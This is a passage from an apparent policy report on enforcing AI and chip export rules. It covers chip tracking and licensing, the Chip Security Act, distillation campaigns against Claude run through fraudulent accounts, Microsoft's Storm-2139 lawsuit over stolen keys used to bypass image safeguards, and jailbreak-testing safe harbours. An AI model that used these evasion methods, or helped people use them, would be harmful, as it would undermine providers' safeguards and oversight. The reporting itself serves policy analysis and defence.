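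This is often enough when inspectors can get in and the owner has something to lose. A cloud company that expects to buy chips for years risks far more by tampering with 50 of them than those chips are worth. If the owner is a front company with no other assets, inspectors can confiscate the chips, but the people behind the scheme may face no further penalty. If a wealthy owner won't admit inspectors, a government can treat the refusal as a violation and cut off supplies.

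Neither condition holds for chips in a Chinese military laboratory. American inspectors cannot visit, the laboratory does not expect legal shipments, and its engineers can open a chip without worrying about leaving marks. Only tamper resistance would help there, and it would have to withstand attacks by a state.

### Permits that expire

Offline licensing uses tamper resistance to block unlicensed use of a chip. The chip runs only while it has a valid cryptographic permit, which someone has to keep renewing. This permit covers the operation of hardware, whereas frontier AI licensing covers the training or release of a model.

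In the design with thousands of security blocks, each block holds a usage allowance that falls as the chip calculates. To renew it, the block generates a random number, and the licensing authority signs a permit that includes the number. The block checks the signature against a key that the manufacturer built permanently into the chip. An old permit won't work again, because the random number will have changed. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, since someone can load the permit from a file.

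If permits last 90 days and a smuggler diverts a chip ten days after renewal, the buyer gets at most 80 days of use. Shorter permits would reduce this but would also leave honest data centres more exposed to any failure at the licensing authority. If the permit covers a number of calculations instead of a number of days, the smuggler can store the chip and use the remaining calculations later.

Offline licensing could punish an owner whom no court can reach. The authority would refuse to renew the permit that the owner's chips need, much as a DVD player's keys can be revoked. This would work against a wealthy fugitive or a front company with no assets. But the authority's signing key would become a very attractive target for theft. Anyone who stole it could issue permits for every chip that trusted it, much as the leaked HDCP master key let outsiders generate keys for video equipment. The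 authority would then have to replace the chips, because the built-in key that checks permits could not be changed.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | In use | Few inspectors, and owners may have warning |
| Timed, signed replies | Nvidia's tool covers over 100,000 chips | Stolen keys, older chips and remote users |
| Secure meters on chips | Needs research and development | Tampering |
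| Offline licensing | Proposed designs | Tampering and theft of the signing key |

Ansari rates controls as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Ansari puts secure meters in the third group and counts enforcement built into hardware among the least mature controls. Ansari also cites a review that found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. Chipmaking may spread to more countries while engineers develop these mechanisms, which would make a common standard harder to impose.

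### The Chip Security Act

Congress has focused on controls that are closer to being ready. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

The committee's version would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, allow reliable checks on whether someone has diverted the chip. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists as possibilities on-site audits, location trackers and legal attestations, which are companies' formal statements about their chips, not reports signed by the chips. Commerce would choose, and Rehman points out that one mechanism would be enough. A chip could therefore comply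 without ever answering a timed signal.

The committee also gave Commerce more time than the original bill had:

| Duty | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a mechanism for exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Set up reporting of failed checks and tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Require stronger mechanisms if suitable | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

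Stronger mechanisms might therefore not be required until about four years after the bill became law, if ever. A June text from the US House of Representatives (2026) kept the one-year deadline for basic mechanisms.

The reporting duty became more demanding. An August 2025 draft from the US House of Representatives (2025) required licence holders to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with, so a company that never checked would have had little to report. Under the March 2026 text, Commerce must write a rule requiring a report whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. A chip that stopped replying would then have to be reported even if nobody knew where it was.

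The 2025 text says that nothing in the bill requires mechanisms that could hinder a chip's performance, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing disables a device outside a permitted area.) Commerce could not have used that bill to require offline licensing. A chip found in China would keep working, and any deterrence would have to come from penalties for the people who sent it there.

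Supporters have spent much of 2026 trying to attach the bill to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By July, the effort involved three measures on exports to China, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Besides this bill, the other two would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict chipmaking equipment.

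Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed to include them in the defense bill. As of 4 December, the final text was unpublished and both chambers had yet to vote on it. If the bill becomes law that month with the one-year deadline intact, Commerce will have until December 2027 to require the first mechanisms.

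Scott gave his approval shortly before a televised hearing with Jensen Huang, who acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia still described Huang as its chief executive on 30 November, despite earlier reports that he had resigned.

### Objections to the bill

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives told him in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*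 (2026).

Foster has an obvious stake in the bill, but Nvidia's later actions support his account. Less than three weeks after the interview, the company announced that foreign neoclouds would have to use its own location tool, which makes it hard to argue that basic tracking is impossible. The industry's stronger argument is that nobody has tested the method at global scale, particularly against owners who are trying to cheat. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a catch-22 because the industry opposes deployment and then cites the lack of it. A compulsory trial on part of the exported stock, with testers paid to defeat the method, would be better evidence than either side's assurances.

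Nvidia has put more emphasis on security. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could find and use them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The Action Fund responds that software for timed replies would be visible to the owner, would use channels that data centres already have for managing chips, and could not switch anything off. This answers the concern about kill switches well but the broader security concern less completely, since any program that answers outside signals can contain mistakes. Still, a flaw in a location program should do less damage than one in a program that can shut down a data centre.

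Foster plans to go further by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, verified before a chip could connect. Nvidia's objection would apply much more strongly to that proposal.

Some critics fear that location checks would enable surveillance. Supporters answer that a chip's rough position reveals much less than the power and temperature data operators already collect, and that companies would hold the location data and contact the government only about a problem. Whether the government's access stays that limited depends on how Commerce uses its powers, since the March 2026 text lets the department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman thinks this record should be compulsory because it would help enforcement and could later help verify a treaty. Foreign companies worried about American monitoring would probably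 object to it.

Trade groups also say that tracking would make American chips harder to sell. The Action Fund argues that tracking could increase exports, because a government that can see where chips are has less reason to restrict whole regions. O'Gara and colleagues make a similar argument about countries that smugglers use as transit points. A buyer in Malaysia, for example, now generally needs an export licence and might prefer a location check to a two-month wait. But the bill would not guarantee looser export controls in return for tracking, and the Congressional Budget Office expects it to increase the number of licences that BIS denies.

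Rehman supports the bill's aim but objects that it calls for "periodic" inspections without saying that they must be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can hide evidence. If inspectors visit once a year on a fixed date and the owner can always prepare, the chance of catching a violation is close to zero. If they instead have a one-in-twelve chance of arriving unannounced each month, they still average one visit a year, but an owner who breaks the rules all year has about a 65% chance of at least one surprise visit.

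The word "periodic" allows Commerce to order surprise inspections, so the department could provide for them in its rules. It would still need people to carry them out, and BIS has few officers abroad. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the bill would require ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031, but the work it lists is writing rules and reports, processing licences and identifying unlicensed exporters, not carrying out inspections.

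## Terms of service for cloud computing and hosted models

Someone who uses a hosted model needs the provider's servers for every answer, so the provider can punish a customer within seconds by closing the account. A smuggled chip, by contrast, keeps working in a country to which its export is banned. Cloud companies that rent out chips can also close accounts, and both kinds of company reserve this right in their terms of service. The main weakness of this penalty is that a banned customer can often open another account.

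### From sign-up to lawsuit

Enforcement starts with a contract. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined 86 generative AI tools and found that all had terms. Few users read them, but American courts enforce terms against people who clicked "I agree". *Putting GenAI on Notice* (Atkinson, 2025) explains that courts are more reluctant when a website merely links to its terms and treats continued use as consent. AI providers seldom have to rely on this weaker form of consent, because users normally click to agree when they open an account.

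The terms give providers wide discretion. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the terms of six services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These terms made users solely responsible for whether outputs met the provider's rules, and users could lose their accounts if outputs broke them. Newman and Sawicki found that the overwhelming majority of providers could change their terms at any time. About half required arbitration, but many of these exempted intellectual property claims, which lets a provider take a copying claim to court.

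The provider also needs some idea of who the customer is. An email address and a payment card are quick to check but easy to fake or steal. Anthropic, which makes Claude, can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Most customers therefore never have to prove their identity, but a violator may have used the model for weeks before being asked to.

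Monitoring depends on what the provider can see. Some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider does not keep their messages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported regions access to Claude and used a zero data retention service to hide their questions.

The next step is suspension, which a provider can impose without a judge, a named defendant or more proof than it requires itself. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026 after one of its filters blocked help with research to make a virus more transmissible. The operator returned within days and later used subscriptions under new identities.

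To enforce its terms against someone in court, a provider has to identify who used the account, and its logs may lead only to a reseller. It can sue unnamed defendants and ask the court to order email, payment and hosting companies to hand over their records, which takes weeks or months. It can also refer the case to the police, who have stronger powers but decide which cases to pursue.

In the deterrence formula, suspending an account is a likely punishment but a small one. A software company whose product runs on Claude has good reason to obey the terms because it could lose its business if suspended, but someone with a stolen card would only have to get another account.

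### Twenty-four thousand accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of breaking its terms to collect training data from Claude. It said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers.

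Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and information from other firms. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot verify much of this.

Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint in a letter of 12 February to the House committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. According to the law and policy site Just Security, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had disguised their access by going through other companies' routers. Google complained that month of a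 campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model.

Anthropic's February totals come to about 667 exchanges per account. If an account lasted a month, that would be about 22 a day, which a programmer could easily send. The average conceals large differences, since Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts and must have sent thousands of requests through each. Later campaigns varied just as much:

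| Campaign in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, six weeks from late April | 28.8 million | 25,000 | about 27 |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

A limit on each account's message volume would have caught Alibaba at its peak, but probably none of the others. Suppose a provider has 10 million honest accounts, and 2% of them send more than 27 messages a day. If it flagged every account above that level, it would flag 200,000 honest accounts and at most 25,000 of Alibaba's, so at least eight in nine flagged accounts would be honest.

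Coordination is a better sign than volume. Anthropic looked for accounts that shared payment methods, sent synchronized requests or repeated variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times. Even these signs have limits. The Moonshot traffic in the table consisted of requests from Moonshot's customers, who thought they were using its Kimi model. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed the requests to Claude, showed customers the answers and kept at least some of them for training. Because each request came from a real person with a real task, its content gave little indication of what Moonshot was doing.

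The cost of replacing accounts helps explain why bans did not stop the copying. Assuming a new account cost $5, 24,000 of them would cost $120,000, or less than a cent per exchange. Identity checks that raised the price to $50 would raise the cost per exchange to about 7.5 cents. Banning accounts ten times sooner would have the same effect, and doing both would raise it to about 75 cents, or $12 million for 16 million exchanges. The two measures therefore multiply each other's effect, although $12 million may still be cheap for a large company.

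Better defences did change some behaviour. Anthropic says that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, stopped trying to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. Zhipu's staff moved to an older Claude model and an American competitor's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. As with jailbreaks, much of the benefit of one company's strong controls depends on the controls at other companies.

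### What governments and rivals did next

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that by April the three companies were sharing information about these campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. Sharing makes a ban a stronger penalty if an account network exposed at one company also loses access to the others. The same month, the White House accused China in a memo of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to copy American models, as the security association ASIS reported. Two House committees also opened an investigation that month.

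The copying continued. In June Anthropic told senators about the Alibaba campaign. Its September report attributed about 190 million exchanges since March to five companies, nearly twelve times the February total. It attributed 151 million of these to Alibaba. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, and the two totals cover different periods. Still, when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

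The American government also made accusations. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese labs that had built models on "theft" (Fedasiuk, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, 2026). The next day the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had copied Fable to build Kimi K3, but he did not explain how the government knew (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot's use of its Opus models at length but does not mention Moonshot using Fable, so the public evidence for that part of the accusation is thin.

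Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of October, the US government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation. A listing might add less than it seems to, because exporters already need a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies. Treasury sanctions that cut a company off from dollar payments would probably hurt Alibaba or Xiaomi far more, since both do a lot of business abroad.

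Congress has considered two main bills:

- The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would identify foreign companies that copy models and expose them to sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it without objection, according to 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, a Taiwanese news report. In mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it.
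- The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced in October, would have the government's standards agency write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The agency would first have to define a distillation attack, as Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, points out.

Critics of the first bill object that it relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which differ between companies and change often. A provider could in effect decide what counts as grounds for federal sanctions by changing its terms. 何 reports a proposal to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic copying, and to publish a summary of the evidence against each company named. Fedasiuk also wants the government to punish the fraud but not distillation itself, because the whole industry uses it.

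Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit against the three companies when Lichtenberg (2026) reported on its accusations in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*. In its September report, Anthropic lists bans, filters and identity checks among its responses, but no legal action.

### The accused companies and the charge of hypocrisy

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered the February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba did not respond to the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), the newspaper instead quoted Tian Feng, who called the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation was widely used. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused of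 buying records of Claude conversations to train its own models.

After American security agencies warned about distillation, China's commerce ministry replied on 9 September that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate. It objects to false identities, stolen cards and use without permission, which the ministry's point about the technique does not address.

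Many people outside China had little sympathy for Anthropic either. American developers trained their models on other people's work, often without asking. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else's Work* notes that OpenAI and Microsoft were hit with a new copyright suit over about 400 local newspapers the same day the Alibaba accusation became public.

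The charge of hypocrisy creates a legal difficulty for AI developers, though it doesn't excuse opening accounts with stolen cards. Atkinson argues that when a company's software copies a website, including terms that forbid copying for AI training, the company has notice of those terms and should be bound by them. An AI developer that sues over its own terms of service would find it awkward to argue that website owners' terms don't bind its data collectors.

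### Claims a provider could bring

Breach of contract is the most obvious claim, and it can succeed. In 2017 the networking site LinkedIn told the company hiQ to stop collecting data from its members' profiles. hiQ sued, and LinkedIn counterclaimed for breach of contract. A court ruled in 2022 that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. But a contract binds only the parties to it. If an AI lab uses an account that a reseller opened, the lab may never have agreed to the terms. The same problem can arise when a company buys conversations that other people have had with a model, as SenseTime allegedly did with Claude.

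Copyright law can also prevent a provider from enforcing its terms. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a data-collection company, partly because X was using its terms to control copying of posts that it didn't own. A distiller could make a similar argument about Claude's answers, depending on whether anyone owns a model's outputs. The provider would also have to prove its losses, which is difficult if the customer paid the normal price for each answer.

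The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, bans accessing a computer without authorisation. Courts have become wary of applying it to people who only break a website's rules. In 2009 a judge threw out Lori Drew's conviction for breaking MySpace's terms with a false profile. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not break the Act by searching a database in return for a bribe, because he was allowed to use that database.

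The Act is more useful to a provider after it has banned a user. Facebook sent Power Ventures a letter telling it to stop collecting users' data and blocked its internet address. Power Ventures switched addresses and continued, and an appeals court ruled in 2016 that its access after the letter was unauthorised. An AI provider that bans a lab's accounts and writes to its headquarters would therefore have a better case if the lab regained access.

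A company suing under the Act usually has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. A jury found in 2024 that Booking.com had broken the Act by getting other companies to access Ryanair's website, but the judge overturned the verdict because Ryanair had not proved enough loss. AI providers should therefore keep careful records of what their investigations cost.

Fraud law fits the use of false identities better. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions of contractors who lied to win work, even though the government had not shown that they meant to cause a financial loss. Prosecutors could probably use the same reasoning against a lab that lied about its identity but paid its bills. However, only prosecutors can bring a federal wire-fraud charge directly, and they would need to get the defendants into an American court.

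Trade-secret law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Answers that a provider sells to the public are hard to describe as secret, and the law permits reverse engineering. But in 2024 an appeals court upheld a finding that using an automated program to take millions of insurance quotes misappropriated the database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A provider would have a stronger case if someone took the reasoning that a model produces before its answer, when the provider hides that reasoning from customers. Several of the campaigns allegedly tried to extract it.

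虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026) points to two remaining obstacles: defendants abroad are hard to prosecute, and a provider would struggle to prove which of a competitor's abilities came from the provider's outputs. According to 何, the White House takes a similar view of the hacking and trade-secret laws. Fedasiuk thinks the government already has the legal tools it needs. These views partly concern different tools, because the government can impose sanctions without winning a lawsuit, while a provider depends on the courts.

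### Microsoft and Storm-2139

Microsoft went to court when outsiders misused its AI service. In July 2024 it found that people were using access keys stolen from its customers to generate images that its safeguards were supposed to block. Some members of the group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, built the tools, others adapted them and sold access, and buyers used them to make harmful images, including fake sexual images of celebrities.

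In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in federal court in Virginia. Its claims included unauthorised computer access, circumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and racketeering. These claims avoided many of the problems with terms of service, because someone who uses a stolen key never had permission to use the service. Microsoft also had paying customers who were victims of the theft.

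The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, and let Microsoft seize a website at the centre of the operation, which it used to gather evidence about the group. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States, but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. It also said it was preparing to refer cases to law enforcement.

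According to Microsoft, the seizure disrupted the service and set members against each other. They speculated in online chats about who would be named, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame other people. Members also published personal information about the lawyers. Nobody has published an estimate of how much misuse fell, and some customers may have moved to another seller or to an open-weight image model.

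The case worked as well as it did partly because the group was small and relied on a website that an American court could reach. Anonymity was also one of the group's main protections, so naming its members was itself a penalty. DeepSeek and Alibaba are already famous, so a lawsuit would reveal little about who they are. But they have more money to lose than the members of Storm-2139, particularly Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York.

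### Identity checks for rented chips

Cloud companies face a similar problem when a customer barred from buying chips rents them instead. For years, American export rules did little to prevent this. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a review by the law firm Wiley.

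In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules for American cloud companies. The rules would have required the companies to collect and verify the names, addresses, payment details and owners of foreign customers, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Cloud companies complained about the cost and warned that customers would go to foreign competitors. Commerce had not finished the rules when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind them in January 2025.

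Members of Congress have proposed bills to close the gap. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by a large majority in January 2026, would let the government control remote use of chips much as it controls their export. A narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June and would allow but not require cloud companies to report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). A right to report helps companies that worry about breaking their promises of confidentiality, but it does not make unwilling companies look for misuse.

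The November 2026 data-centre rule goes further for large customers. It applies when a data centre will provide a Chinese-headquartered company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100s. Sellers and operators have to know who ultimately owns a customer to tell whether the rule applies. In practice they therefore need to check identities, although the rule doesn't set out a form for every customer to fill in.

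The threshold spares small customers, but it also allows some of the conduct that worries American developers. A few hundred H100s would be enough to fine-tune a model on copied answers. A customer might also stay below the limit by splitting its work among several data centres, unless BIS adds the rentals together. An ownership check works only if customers disclose their owners truthfully. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up a shell company with no visible link to its parent to resell access to American models and collect the conversations.

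### The cost to honest testers

Researchers who test a model's safeguards often have to do what its terms forbid. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack, a researcher has to ask it to, and the provider's monitoring may not distinguish the test from a real attempt. The researcher can lose their account, and other work that depends on it, without a chance to explain. Some researchers avoid such tests, so providers hear about fewer weaknesses.

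In 2024 researchers asked the U.S. Copyright Office for an exemption from the ban on circumvention so that they could test AI models for bias and other harms. The Office refused that October. It accepted that the research was valuable but found that much of it did not legally count as circumvention. The main threat to researchers came from providers' terms and account bans, which a copyright exemption could not change.

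Criminal law has been less of a threat to researchers since 2022, when the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring computer-fraud charges over good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing, and it less clearly covers testing for racial bias than testing for security flaws.

In March 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules on disclosure, and not to suspend their accounts. Because a provider cannot easily tell who is acting in good faith, the group suggested that universities or other independent bodies approve researchers in advance, with an appeals process for mistaken bans. More than 350 people signed a letter supporting the idea.

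OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to sue people who report ordinary security flaws under their disclosure rules, and both have paid for jailbreaks through special programmes. In 2025 each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its safeguards on biological or chemical weapons. The companies gave testers permission to attack these safeguards, but chose the participants and the test questions. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard promise of legal protection for AI research that its clients can adopt.

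Protection from suspension is harder to offer because impostors will also try to obtain it. Anthropic found that distillers often set up fraudulent accounts through programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it tightened the checks on all three. It now argues that it can safely offer its models' most advanced biology skills only through programmes for vetted users. A university laboratory can probably pass the vetting, but an independent researcher with no institution to vouch for them may find it much harder.

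## Licence terms on downloadable models

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor how people use their copies or shut off their access. It can leave gaps in what the model knows, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but against most other misuse it has only the licence. To enforce the licence, it has to learn of a violation from someone else, work out who is responsible and go to court.

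### How the terms are meant to reach later users

Meta's licence for its Llama models lets people use, change and share them, provided they avoid a list of forbidden uses. The list for Llama 4, reproduced in the software licence catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB, includes generating spam, impersonating people without permission and writing fake reviews. Meta can end the Llama 3 licence over any breach and require the user to delete the model immediately, according to ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms.

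Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) are a family of licences that any developer can adopt. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, describe a website they set up to help people write them. Each licence starts with ten compulsory restrictions, and users can add up to fifteen more. Users created just over 300 licences in 14 months. Bans on disinformation were among the most popular choices, and bans on uses that risk death or injury were among the least popular. The researchers think users saw physical harm as a less likely result of a model that writes text.

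The licences require people who share a model to pass these restrictions on, because the restrictions would achieve little if they bound only the first person to download it. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who shares the model, or a modified version, to include a copy of the agreement. The Llama 3.1 licence, as reproduced by the security company CrowdStrike, requires a notice in every copy. Anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to improve another model, and then distributes that model, must also start its name with "Llama".

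In practice, restrictive licence terms often disappear when developers adapt or reuse a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced how people adapt one another's models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and found that licences tend to become more permissive with each round of adaptation. It concluded that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in 35.5% of cases where developers built a model into an application, they replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. If each hand-over had a one-in-three chance of removing the restrictions, they would survive three hand-overs about 30% of the time.

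### How common use restrictions are

McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most downloaded models on the site in January 2026.

| Terms | Licensed models, 2025 | Top 500 models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
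| Standard open-source licence | 61.5% | 61.4% |
| Restrictions on use | 12.1% | 21.2% |

The figures in the first row are similar partly by coincidence, because the 2026 figure counts only permissive licences, while the 2025 figure also counts licences that require people to share their changes. The 12.1% comes to roughly 78,000 models, or less than 5% of all models on the site. An earlier study found that the share rose from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. It may have fallen since, although the two studies may have counted differently.

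Most popular models come with no use restrictions to enforce. Some developers publish restrictions that conflict with their own licences. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the top 500 models, but it releases most of them under the Apache licence, which grants broad rights to use and share a work for any purpose. Chae and colleagues argue that this licence leaves no legal room for a separate list of forbidden uses, and the Qwen model pages don't mention the list.

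### Whether there is anything to license

Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that even properly written restrictions would be hard to enforce in an American court. They start from how open-source licences normally work. Copying someone's copyrighted software without permission is illegal, and the licence grants permission on certain conditions. A person who breaks those conditions infringes the copyright, whether or not they ever agreed to anything. If nobody owns a copyright in the thing being copied, nobody needs permission, and the conditions can't be enforced this way.

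American copyright protects only what a human author has created. The Copyright Office compares prompting an AI to instructing a commissioned artist. The user may ask for a poem in the style of Shakespeare, but the machine determines the words. Henderson and Lemley see training similarly, since developers choose the data and method but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and the weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

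Henderson and Lemley distinguish model weights from compiled software, which courts protect by copyright even though it is also a long string of numbers. They argue that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote by hand, whereas weights have no human-written original. A developer could instead claim copyright in its collection of training data, but gathering whatever is available online probably isn't creative enough. The software that runs a model is easier to protect, but users can replace it with other software that does the same job.

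Model outputs have the same problem, and most developers have given up any rights in them. Google claims no rights in what people generate with Gemma, and OpenAI and Anthropic assign any rights they have to the user.

Even if courts ruled that weights are copyrightable, the owner could enforce some licence terms only as a contract. Courts distinguish these terms from conditions tied to the copyright itself. A ban on sending spam has little to do with copying the model, so a court could easily treat it as only a contractual promise.

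### The limits of contract

Without a copyright, a developer can enforce the licence only against people who agreed to it. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page must click to accept the terms, but others regularly upload copies with the terms changed or missing. Someone who downloads one of those copies may not have agreed to any terms.

Federal copyright law can also override, or "preempt", a contract, as it did when the social network X sued Bright Data. American courts disagree about how far preemption goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court in Chicago enforced a contractual ban on commercial use of a database, reasoning that a contract binds only its parties, while copyright applies to everyone. In 2022, an appeals court in New York applied preemption more broadly. The lyrics site Genius had accused Google of breaching its terms by copying its transcriptions,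 but Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that copyright law preempted the claim.

Henderson and Lemley see training a model on another model's outputs as almost identical to the Genius case, so they expect bans on building competing models to be the first to fail. This reasoning would weaken a contract claim over the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported, but not a claim over the fake identities used in them. Terms against harmful uses have a better chance of being enforced because they serve a purpose other than controlling copies. For example, a ban on impersonating real people protects their privacy and reputation.

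A developer that gets past these obstacles must still prove its losses. If someone uses a free model to make fake nude images of a stranger, the stranger suffers most of the harm. Suppose the user gains $1,000 from the images and the developer can prove a loss of only $500. The break-even probability is $1,000 divided by $500, or 200%, so damages would not deter the user even if a lawsuit were certain.

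### Replies to the argument

Henderson and Lemley predict that model weights probably fall outside copyright. Chae and colleagues agree but note that there is no settled precedent. A developer could point to the many human choices that go into training a model, and a court might find enough authorship in them for copyright to apply.

A German ruling gives developers another possible argument. On 31 July 2026 a Munich court held that a model hosted on German servers infringed copyright because it had memorised protected songs, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*. The same reasoning would presumably apply to text written by a developer, who could train a model to memorise that text and then claim that anyone who copies the weights also copies the text.

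Henderson and Lemley considered this idea and thought developers would avoid it, because it concedes the main point of the copyright owners who are suing them. The Munich decision makes the concession less damaging in Germany, where a court has already accepted the point. Conceding it would still be dangerous in the United States. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) shows 100 copyright suits against AI companies there as of 3 April.

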